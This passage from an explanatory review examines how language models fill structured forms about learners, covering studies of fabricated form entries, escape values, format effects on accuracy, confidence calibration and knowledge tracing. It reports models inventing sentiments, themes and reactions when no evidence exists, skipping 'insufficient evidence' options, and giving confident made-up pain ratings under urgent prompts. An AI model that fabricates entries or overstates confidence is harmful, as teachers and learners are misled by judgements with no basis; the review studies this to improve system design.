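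A model that refused every form would also score 0%, so Usman included controls with real evidence. When the tickets contained a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. For the social media posts, Usman supplied three replies that all expressed the same view, and the judge found no fabrication in the prose answers. The refusals therefore depended on the missing evidence, and the judge was not flagging every claim about public opinion.

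### Why a warning or an escape value may not be enough

Usman tested whether an instruction could solve the problem, telling models not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no information about reactions. In an earlier version of the prose task, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. On the form without escape values, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by filling the form with nulls, and Opus did well with or without the instruction. There were only ten trials per model, but the contrast is large for GPT-5.5. An instruction that appears to work in a chat window may stop working once a developer adds a form.

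Escape values worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but Haiku still invented entries in 58% of trials, Sonnet in 90%, and the nine open-weight models in 60% to 100%. Usman tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding that explicitly allowed the escape value, to rule out that they were unable to produce it. All five still invented entries in every trial.

In about 200 trials, these models used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. In a typical form, the model entered a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, then marked the evidence about controversy as insufficient.

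Usman takes this pattern to mean that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean not giving an answer. A simpler possible explanation is that they did not treat the replies as missing, since the same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. In either case, adding "insufficient evidence" to the list of options did not help.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with a JSON form whose first field was a choice between "answer" and "abstain", and with an instruction to abstain if the supplied text was insufficient. As the title states, this approach failed when the text was misleading. A learner's record can also mislead, for example if it contains many right answers on a related but easier skill.

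### What carries over to school reports

The table rewrites Maya's form in Usman's three formats. The entries are invented to show the difference and do not come from a model.

| Question | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery level | "She got three of four sums right, which is too few to judge." | "Insufficient evidence" | "Developing" |
| Misconceptions | "She may have added the numerators and the denominators once." | One tentative entry, second entry null | The same entry, plus "Does not understand equivalent fractions" |
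| Attitude | "Four typed answers do not show this." | Null | "Maya is motivated and keeps trying" |

If GPT-5.5's results on the support tickets carried over to student assessment, the mastery level would be the most dangerous field and the free-text remark on attitude would be safer. Replacing that remark with a choice of "positive", "mixed" or "negative" would make the form tidier but leave no room for a caveat.

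In any subject, if a closed list contains no honest option, every valid entry is wrong. The percentages do not apply as broadly, because Usman removed the evidence completely. A school record usually contains some evidence, such as Maya's four answers, and the question is how much it can support. The closest parallel in a school report is a field about something the software never recorded, such as behaviour in class. Usman expects similar results for other kinds of record but tested only two kinds, with artificial examples in English.

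*EduGraph* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test on educational data and uses newer models. EduGraph connects the Chinese school curriculum with evidence about individual learners. It separates the concept a question tests from the difficulty a learner's response reveals, and it does not treat a wrong answer alone as enough to establish a misconception. The system can record "none" when the evidence supports no difficulty on its list, or "unclear" when the evidence is inconclusive.

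The researchers tested this on 800 real observations, which included questions, responses and tutoring dialogues, and averaged the results over five language models. When the reference answer was that no difficulty had been shown, a simpler version that gave each observation a single label still named a difficulty 95.7% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the full system. In one example with no student work, the simpler version still reported a problem with converting units.

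The gap between 95.7% and 2.9% is not due to the format alone, because the simpler version also did not separate the tested concept from the learner's difficulty. A narrower comparison kept the full system but removed the option to abstain. This lowered the F1 score for learners' difficulties from 0.475 to 0.238 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and from 0.568 to 0.311 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real difficulties or names false ones. Some fall was inevitable, because a model that cannot abstain must name a difficulty even in cases without one, and each such answer counts as an error. A teacher would still have to deal with these errors.

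The study's reference answers are a weakness. Language models drafted them and two teachers confirmed them, but agreement between the drafting models was only moderate, and teachers may accept a plausible draft that they would not have written themselves. The results are still good evidence that newer models working on real school data name difficulties too readily if they cannot abstain.

Models may also fail to use an escape value, such as "abstain", when marking. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had nine models mark 19,000 answers to medical questions as "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain"; five of the models had also written the answers. Seven models abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. Doctors marking the same answers abstained more often on harder questions,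 with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest and 13.7% on the hardest.

The doctors were supposed to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, which is different from lacking evidence about a learner. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models that never abstained, agreed with the doctors' consensus almost as well as an individual doctor did, so never abstaining was not necessarily a mistake. The study shows that models rarely use an available escape value, but not how often they should have used it.

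Even when a model uses an escape value such as "not documented", it may not use it consistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, studied forms that recorded each finding from hospital discharge summaries as "yes", "no" or "not documented". When three differently worded prompts for the same form led to different entries, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

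The equivalent distinction in a school report is between "not mastered" and "not shown". The difference matters to a child because the first means she lacks a skill and the second means nobody has checked. Murin's results suggest that a small change in the prompt could move many learners from one category to the other. Agreement between the prompts on these three-way fields was no better with GPT-5.4 than with the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show which entries were right.

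### Lost accuracy on answerable questions

The experiments so far used questions that the evidence could not settle. Researchers also debate whether a fixed format makes models less accurate on questions that do have an answer. This debate began when Tam and colleagues (2024) reported that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. Many researchers then blamed constrained decoding, because blocking tokens one at a time can steer a model away from the answer it would otherwise have written.

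*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, either freely or in one of four formats such as JSON, with and without constrained decoding. The "format tax" is the accuracy of free answers minus the accuracy of formatted ones.

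Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format in the prompt. The researchers compared 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it.

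These averages don't show how many individual answers changed. Of the answers that were right in free text, 24.1% became wrong when the model was told to use a format, even though the format was not enforced. The average fell much less because other answers went from wrong to right. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, but a school that checks only the average could miss how many learners' results depend on the format.

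One likely cause is that models write less when they have to fill in a form, and leaving out written steps can remove part of the reasoning. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one, and answers were most likely to go wrong where the length changed most.

Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. In one method, the model first answered freely and then copied its answer into the format in a second request. Compared with formatting directly, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and made two worse. The other method, which let the model do hidden reasoning before its visible answer, improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse.

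Three of the four closed models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes improved. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 percentage points. But when the researchers enforced XML, another machine-readable format, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 59 points, as it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculations. This did not happen with JSON, so a result for one format may not hold for another.

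### Hard problems and long forms

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the accuracy a model loses to an answer format depends on how close the model is to the limit of its ability. None of the four models tested lost a significant amount of accuracy to any format on primary-school word problems, but two lost a great deal on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics collection.

In earlier work, the loss of accuracy might have come from the extra instructions needed to request a detailed form, rather than from the form itself. Fan therefore also tested a third prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose. The table gives the percentage of hard mathematics problems that each model answered correctly.

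| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The format clearly mattered for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, but for different reasons. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers before they were complete. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prose prompt. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and raising it barely helped.

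This also helps to explain why Haiku lost no accuracy in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used simple forms with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Fan's longer form had fields for the known values, the approach, and every step with a check. When Fan used a light form with one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, about as well as in prose, so long forms hurt its accuracy more than JSON itself did.

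Very short forms that leave a model no room to work out the problem can also lower its accuracy. GPT-4o scored 17% when the form had room only for the final answer, and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer directly through a function call, a way of passing values to another program.

"Capacity" is an imprecise explanation. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in prose, so accuracy alone did not predict which would do worse on the forms. Fan points out that Sonnet needed far fewer tokens to solve the same problems and so had more to spare. Sonnet's score on the longest form, the condition a developer would most want to rely on, did not replicate. It was 93% in one set of runs but only 60% and 63% in later checks. Because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable, Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's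 service, but cannot confirm this.

Stronger models may still lose a little accuracy on very hard problems when they answer in JSON. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pooling these results with those from a set of science questions gave a significant difference, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results.

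The October study by Nguyen and colleagues supports the view that constrained decoding is not the main cause of lost accuracy. In its experiments on eleven open-weight models, reasoning inside JSON often gave worse results than reasoning freely. But with the same prompt and expected format, enforcing the format and ruling out impossible answers consistently improved results. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the constraint required exactly four letters. Constraints of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

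Lee and colleagues had found a small average loss from enforcement, so the two studies do not fully agree. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it from the required format, which makes enforcement look more useful.

These experiments all tested how well models solve problems themselves. They give only indirect evidence of how well models judge a learner's work. The results on easy problems suggest that JSON would do little harm when a model marks fraction sums like Maya's. The risk is greater when a small model marks a long proof, especially if it has to fill in many rubric scores that may largely repeat one another.

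### Changes to the form that the results support

Every closed list about a learner should include an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence", and no list should require a minimum number of entries. Maya's form would then offer "insufficient evidence" as a mastery level and accept one misconception or none. This change worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus 4.8, but it was not reliable for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or any of the nine open-weight models in PhantomFill. Schools that choose small models to save money, or to keep pupils' data on their own computers, may therefore be using models with which the change is unreliable.

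The software can make some of these decisions without the model, because it already records how many questions a learner has answered on each skill. If Maya has answered none on decimals, the program can print "not assessed" and leave decimals out of the model's form. It can also remove "mastered" from the list of options until she has answered a set number of questions. This uses constrained decoding to rule out entries that the evidence cannot support, much as Nguyen and colleagues ruled out answers with the wrong number of letters. None of these studies tested this approach on school reports. It does not depend on the model abstaining, but it would not catch a poor judgement once a learner had answered enough questions.

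"Not mastered" and "not shown" need separate definitions, preferably with examples. Given the instability Murin found, developers should also try several wordings of the prompt and check whether learners' classifications switch between the two. Merging the categories would make the results look more consistent but hide the distinction the teacher needs.

For difficult marking, the model should reason before it gives a verdict, either in a field placed before the mark or in a separate request. A separate request costs more and takes longer. It also doesn't help when the evidence can't settle the question. A model might first write that four sums are too few to judge Maya, but if the second request allows only "mastered", "developing" or "not mastered", the model must still choose one.

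Forms should be short but leave enough room for the answer. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to copy information from long documents into JSON. None produced a valid result on a form with 369 fields. Turning on the model providers' structured-output modes reduced the share of valid results across all forms from 51% to 37%, partly because the services rejected some forms as too complex. A school report covering dozens of skills would be safer split into several small forms.

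The form should also let the model decline the whole task, for example by returning a status of "insufficient data" with a reason, as Opus devised. The software then has to show that result to the teacher instead of asking the model again until it gives a mark. A confidence score is not a substitute, because a model that invents an entry can also make up the score.

Before using a system, developers can test it on records with the evidence removed, as Usman did, and on matching records with enough evidence to judge. They should repeat the test for each form and each new version of the model, since Sonnet's results changed completely between social posts and support tickets. If a model can answer "insufficient evidence" but still gives a mastery level for a learner whose record contains no evidence, rewording the option is unlikely to be enough, and the software should withhold the field.

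## Experiments on confidence: do models notice how little they know?

A form can also ask the model to rate its confidence in each entry. If these ratings were reliable, the software could show a teacher the confident entries and hold back the others. To be reliable, the ratings would have to be lower when a judgement is likely to be wrong, especially when there is little evidence for it. Researchers have tested whether ratings are lower for wrong marks on real students' answers. The research on how ratings change when there is little evidence comes mostly from medicine and probability puzzles.

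### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts judgements into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgements that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of judgements in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 judgements, 60 with a stated confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a stated confidence of 0.75. If 48 of the 60 (80%) and 26 of the 40 (65%) are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

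A low ECE does not make a confidence score useful. In this example, 74 of the 100 marks were right. A model that gave every mark a confidence score of 0.74 would have an ECE of zero, but a teacher could not tell which 26 marks to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right mark has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

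### Confidence in marks

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven open-weight models on three collections of student answers: long answers in chemistry, short answers in science, and short answers about electrical circuits. Each model judged whether an answer met one rubric item. The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways. They asked it to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10, ran the same request five times and counted how many runs gave the majority verdict, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the "yes" or "no" it had written.

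The table gives the average ECE for each method across all the models. The other columns give the share of answers that the four larger models could mark automatically with at most 10% of those marks wrong.

| Method | Average ECE | Chemistry | Science | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.166 | 3.8% | 31.0% | 16.6% |
| Five repeated runs | 0.229 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
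| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |

Asking the model how confident it was gave the best calibration, at a fifth of the cost of repeated runs. But the scores were still much too high. Of the self-reported and token-probability scores combined, 86% were above 0.8, while average accuracy was 69% to 78%, depending on the collection and model size. The self-reported scores were also poor at separating right marks from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.61 to 0.64 for the larger models.

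Repeated runs did badly because the runs can agree and still be wrong. All five use the same model and prompt, so if the model misreads a rubric item once, it will probably misread it five times. The votes split only when the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are fairly close. In this study, all five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, but about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote had been wrong, roughly one in six of the unanimous verdicts must have been wrong. Five out of five is also the highest possible score, so a school that found unanimous verdicts too unreliable could not set a stricter threshold.

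Suppose a teacher has 300 answers to mark and accepts a 10% error rate among the automatic marks. Using self-reported confidence, the larger models could mark an average of 93 answers from the science collection, but only 11 from the chemistry collection. About nine of the 93 marks could be wrong, and these would be among the marks with the highest confidence. With a 5% limit, no model could mark more than 19.5% of the answers, or about 58.

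A real school would probably do worse, because these percentages come from answers whose correct marks were already known. Earlier marking systems chose their threshold on a separate set of answers that people had marked, according to *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026). A school would need to do the same, and a threshold chosen for one topic might not suit the next.

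Correcting a model's confidence scores can help. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) rescaled a model's confidence after training, sent uncertain answers to teachers, and trained the model further on the teachers' corrections. Their system marked 35% to 65% of answers automatically on three collections while agreeing closely with expert markers. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers set a minimum level of agreement (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80) instead of limiting the error rate.

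Part of the problem may be that models overrate whatever they have just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same multiple-choice answer when it was presented as the model's own and as the user's. Confidence was generally higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. For one group of wrong answers, it was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but reached 60% when it was attributed to the model. A developer could therefore try asking for the confidence score in a separate request that presents the mark as someone else's, though the study did not test this on marking.

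Showing the score to a teacher also carries a risk. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people revised their answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing a model's answer. They became more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy did. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence grew again, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

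### Sample size in probability questions

A mastery claim, unlike a confidence score for a single mark, depends on how many questions the learner has answered. Psychologists have long used short puzzles to test whether people take sample size into account. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave three of these puzzles to language models released in 2023 and 2024, running each puzzle 100 times per model.

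One puzzle, published by the psychologist Bar-Hillel in 1979, describes two urns with the same proportions of red and green beads. The small urn holds 10 beads and the large one 100. A player draws 9 beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, noting each bead's colour and putting it back before the next draw. Which urn gives the better chance of guessing the majority colour?

The answer is the large urn, because 15 draws give more information than 9. The urn's size doesn't matter, since each bead goes back before the next draw. If 60% of the beads are red, for example, most of the draws will be red 79% of the time with 15 draws and 73% with 9. The small urn is tempting because 9 draws sound like almost all of its 10 beads.

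The other puzzles are about which of two hospitals has more days when over 60% of newborns are boys, and which of two offices more often records an unusually high average height among the men who register there. In both cases the answer is the smaller one, because averages vary more in small samples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the four most advanced large models in the study.

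| Model | Hospitals | Heights | Urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88 | 0 | 100 |

These results do not show that language models in general neglect sample size. Two of the four models made no mistakes, and current models are much more capable. Progress on the hospital puzzle was already visible in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), where ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard wrongly chose the larger hospital but GPT-4 answered correctly.

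GPT-4 was right about the hospitals 100 times and wrong about the urns 100 times, so it applied the principle in one setting but not in the other. Its urn answers are another example of a model being consistent but wrong. The puzzles are decades old and widely reprinted, so models may have learned the answers from their training text. Each puzzle is also plainly about samples, whereas there is no mention of samples in a request to summarise Maya's progress.

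*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) came closer to that situation, because its prompts mentioned the sample size without asking about it. GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B read about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss. Most people avoided bets with sizeable losses in one version and accepted them in another. The prompt described the experiment as either "very large", with 10,583 people, or "very small", with 43. The models then chose whether to accept the same bets themselves, in 100 sessions for each version and model.

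Both models copied the people they had read about, and sample size made no detectable difference. After reading about cautious people, GPT-4o made choices that implied it weighed losses 1.26 times as heavily as gains when the sample was large and 1.22 times when it was small. For Qwen, the figure was 1.74 in both cases.

The sample size should matter if the report is meant as evidence about people in general. In the cautious version, 60% of people rejected a bet to win $6 or lose $5. With 43 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true share could easily be half. With 10,583 people, the margin is less than one point. But the models were choosing bets for themselves, a choice with no correct answer, and they did not have to state their confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a sample size in the prompt can fail to affect what a model does, but not that the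 models were overconfident about the small sample.

### A transcript with no evidence

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), De and Pavuluri tested what models do when their input contains no relevant evidence. The study covered medical speech, not learners. Its 51 participants read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models had to rate each speaker's pain from 1 to 10 using only a written transcript.

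De and Pavuluri checked that the transcripts were uninformative about pain. A simple statistical model could predict pain from the sound of the recordings somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.62), but not from the words (0.49). Any definite rating based on the words alone was therefore fabricated. The form allowed a null score and had a separate field for abstaining, so every model could decline without breaking the format.

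With ordinary prompts, six of the models abstained at least 99% of the time. All seven could read a rating when there was one, since each extracted at least 94% of the numbers that participants had spoken aloud in other recordings. De and Pavuluri then pressured the models, for example by saying that a doctor needed a rating immediately and that abstaining was not an option. They tried three wordings of this urgent request. The table gives percentages, and a confident score is one for which the model stated a confidence of at least 0.7.

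| Model | Abstained, ordinary prompts | Abstained, urgent prompts (range across wordings) | Gave a confident score, urgent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97 (92–100) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 96 (90–100) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 72 (29–100) | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 59 (14–92) | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 57 (18–100) | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 37 (29–45) | 53 |
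| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 15 (0–45) | 76 |

For some models, abstention depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 abstained on every transcript with one version of the urgent request and on only 18% with another. A developer who tested only one prompt could have concluded either that the model was safe or that it usually failed to abstain under pressure. Even without pressure, Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate fell from 91% to 58% when the prompt no longer said that abstaining was acceptable.

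A model that gives a number after being told not to refuse has not necessarily failed, because it can still report low confidence. When GPT-5.2 and Haiku complied, their stated confidence averaged 0.27 and 0.16, which would have warned a reader who saw it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.77 and 0.76, so their stated confidence gave no such warning. In one case, a model given the words "10 inches" returned a pain score of 10 with complete confidence.

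A school's prompt can put similar pressure on a model, for example by saying that every child must receive a level because reports go home today. If the software then shows the level without the model's confidence, a teacher can't tell a low-confidence guess from a firm judgement. Testing several wordings, including demanding ones, would reveal some of these effects before the system reaches a classroom. The experiment can't show how models treat a small amount of evidence, because its transcripts contained none.

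### When some of the evidence is missing

With partial evidence, confidence should rise and fall with the chance of being right. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call this evidence-state calibration. For a learner's record, their condition would look like this, where c is the stated confidence and p is the probability of a correct judgement:

c(30 answers) − c(3 answers) ≈ p(30 answers) − p(3 answers)

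A model can be well calibrated overall without adjusting its confidence to the amount of evidence. Suppose its mastery judgements are right 60% of the time for records with three answers and 90% of the time for records with thirty. If there are equally many records of each length, a model that always states 75% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, even though it is overconfident about the short records and underconfident about the long ones.

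Li and colleagues tested the condition by showing models the same medical case with different parts of the evidence, such as the patient's history alone or the history with a scan. For each set of evidence, they compared how often the model's diagnosis was right with the probability the model gave to answering instead of seeking more information. They did the same with questions that required facts from several paragraphs.

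For the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was between 0.32 and 0.43 on the three collections. Training the model on cases with varying amounts of evidence raised the correlation to between 0.47 and 0.63. Before this training, the model's confidence therefore responded only loosely to missing evidence.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a small pilot. GPT-4.1-nano read 45 invented cases and had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Its confidence averaged 85% when the evidence was strong and consistent, and fell to between 75% and 78% when some information was missing. Overall it was underconfident, since 93.5% of its diagnoses were right but its confidence averaged 78.4%.

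The model had more trouble with conflicting evidence. When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline but included signs of depression, only 44% of its diagnoses were right, while its confidence stayed at 73%. There were just nine such trials, based on three cases. In cases designed to favour neither diagnosis, its confidence was still 64% to 71%, although a choice between two equally likely options warrants 50%. Maya's record resembles these mixed cases, since her three right answers and her 2/7 support different conclusions.

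In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that a real chemistry student would get the next step of a problem right, using 630 steps from ten students. The students succeeded on about 36% of steps. Given only the student's last remark, the model predicted 69% on average. When the prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average prediction rose to 83%.

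The extra information made the model more overconfident and barely improved its ability to tell successes from failures (the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.57). Its predictions were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.77 between repeated runs. But the longer prompt added several kinds of context at once, so the study does not show the effect of giving a model only more of a student's answers.

### The missing experiment

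Direct evidence shows that language models can be overconfident when they mark students' answers and when they predict students' next steps. The claim that short records cause them to write overconfident summaries of learners is still an inference from medical cases, probability puzzles and a copying task, though the medical results suggest that confidence does fall somewhat when evidence is missing. None of these studies varied the number of answers in a learner's record while keeping the rest the same.

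An experiment could test this with learners who have answered at least 30 questions on one skill and then take a fresh test of, say, 20 questions. The researchers would cut each record to its last 1, 3, 10 and 30 answers, so that every version describes the same learner at the same moment. The model would see one version at a time and fill in the same form, with an escape value and a field for the probability that the learner's success rate is above 80%. The researchers would then compare those probabilities with the fresh test results to see how often they were justified.

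If a learner has answered every question correctly, and we assume a uniform prior, the probability that their true rate is above 80% is 0.36 after one answer, 0.59 after three, 0.91 after ten and 0.999 after thirty. A model that stated about 0.9 for all four versions would not be taking the length of the record into account. If its stated confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.99, it would be using the length but would still be overconfident about the short versions. The model should also abstain less often as the record grows.

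The researchers would need to vary which answers the model sees as well as how many. They should also repeat the test with a written report in place of the form, because a model could lower its confidence score for a short record and still write that Maya "has a secure understanding of fractions". Teachers who do not know the length of the record should rate how certain each report sounds.

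## Tests on student records: estimating mastery and predicting answers

Researchers usually work with records that learning platforms already hold, because giving every learner a fresh test is expensive. They give a model part of a learner's record, have it predict the next answer, and check the prediction against what the learner did. In most of these tests, language models without extra training did little better than a rule that always predicts "correct". Much smaller programs trained on other learners' answers did better. Language models have had more success when the evidence is a conversation, or when the prompt includes the records of similar learners.

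### Why researchers predict the next answer

Mastery of fractions can't be checked directly, but a model's estimate of it can be tested by how well it predicts a learner's next answer. For example, after Maya gets her first three sums right, a model might give her a 90% chance of getting 1/3 + 1/4 right. If she writes 2/7, that counts against the model. Over thousands of learners, a model that tracks mastery well should predict answers better than one that doesn't.

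The next answer is an imperfect measure of mastery because learners guess and slip. Suppose half of a group has a skill, with the guess rate of 0.25 and slip rate of 0.1 from Maya's earlier example. Even a model that identified exactly who had the skill would predict only 82.5% of answers correctly. A model can also predict fairly well from how hard most children find each question, with little information about the individual. A good prediction score therefore does not prove that a model's mastery estimates are correct.

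Accuracy is the share of predictions that come true. If 60% of answers are right, a rule that always predicts "correct" has an accuracy of 60% without using any information about the learner. The AUC, which the last section used for confidence in marks, here measures how well a model's predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. This rule has an AUC of 0.5, because it makes the same prediction for every answer. Even the model that identified exactly who had the skill would have an AUC of only 0.83.

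### Deep knowledge tracing against Llama 3

The usual baseline is deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015. Like Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, it goes through a learner's answers in order and updates its estimates after each one, but it uses a recurrent neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network keeps a list of numbers as a running summary of the learner, and it learns from thousands of other learners' records how each answer should change that summary.

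In a typical version, each answer enters the network as a single code:

code = s + y × K

Here s is the skill's ID number, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is the number of skills. With 149 skills, a wrong answer on skill 12 becomes 12 and a right one becomes 161. After each answer, the network gives a probability of success for every skill. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error between its probability for the skill that came next and the learner's real answer.

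Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared such a network with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used about 450,000 answers that 7,981 students gave on the mathematics platform ASSISTments in 2009 and 2010. The prompt gave the number of each earlier question, the skill it tested and whether the student got it right. Llama had to reply with a single token, 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect", and the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to these two tokens.

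They also fine-tuned a second copy of Llama by continuing its training on the records of 5,784 students. They tested all the models on 724 other students, who got 59% of their answers right.

| | Deep knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B, untuned | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Share of right answers it predicted | 83% | 95% | 78% |
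| Share of wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Training time on student records | 51 seconds | none | 198 hours |

The untuned model missed four out of five wrong answers because its predicted probabilities of a correct answer were far too high. The cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 88% for untuned Llama and 58% for deep knowledge tracing. A developer who has student records can correct for this by raising the cut-off, but the gap in AUC between 0.69 and 0.83 would remain because AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

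Hooshyar and colleagues emphasise prediction errors early in a learner's sequence, when a wrong estimate can delay help or trigger help that the learner doesn't need. The next table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each part of the sequence, at each model's best cut-off. "Steady" students switched between right and wrong answers at most once.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
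| Steady students, deep knowledge tracing | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Steady students, untuned Llama | 39 | 29 | 25 |
| Steady students, fine-tuned Llama | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| Other students, deep knowledge tracing | 31 | 30 | 27 |
| Other students, untuned Llama | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| Other students, fine-tuned Llama | 33 | 33 | 34 |

Both versions of Llama made more errors than deep knowledge tracing early in the sequence, but the fine-tuned version fell further behind later. For steady students, its disadvantage grew from 6 percentage points at the start to 13 late in the sequence. All three models performed poorly on short records, and deep knowledge tracing improved the most with longer ones.

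### Mastery estimates that move the wrong way

A right answer should normally raise the estimate of a learner's mastery, and a wrong one should lower it. Hooshyar and colleagues counted how often the models' estimates moved the wrong way between two attempts at the same skill. This happened in 50% of cases for untuned Llama, about the rate expected by chance, and in 45% for the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model's estimates also changed by an average of 0.29 between attempts, compared with 0.11 for deep knowledge tracing.

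The paper follows one student through 45 answers. At steps 28 to 30, the student correctly answered three questions on multiplying and dividing integers. The fine-tuned model raised its estimate of mastery after the first answer, cut it to 50% after the second and raised it to 85% after the third, still below its level at step 28. With a mastery threshold of 80%, a teacher's screen would have shown "mastered", then "not mastered", then "mastered" again, though all three answers were correct.

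Over the whole sequence, the researchers counted 19 wrong updates by the fine-tuned model and 9 by deep knowledge tracing. In the first half, the counts were 9 and 1. These counts cover only one student, whom the researchers chose as an illustration.

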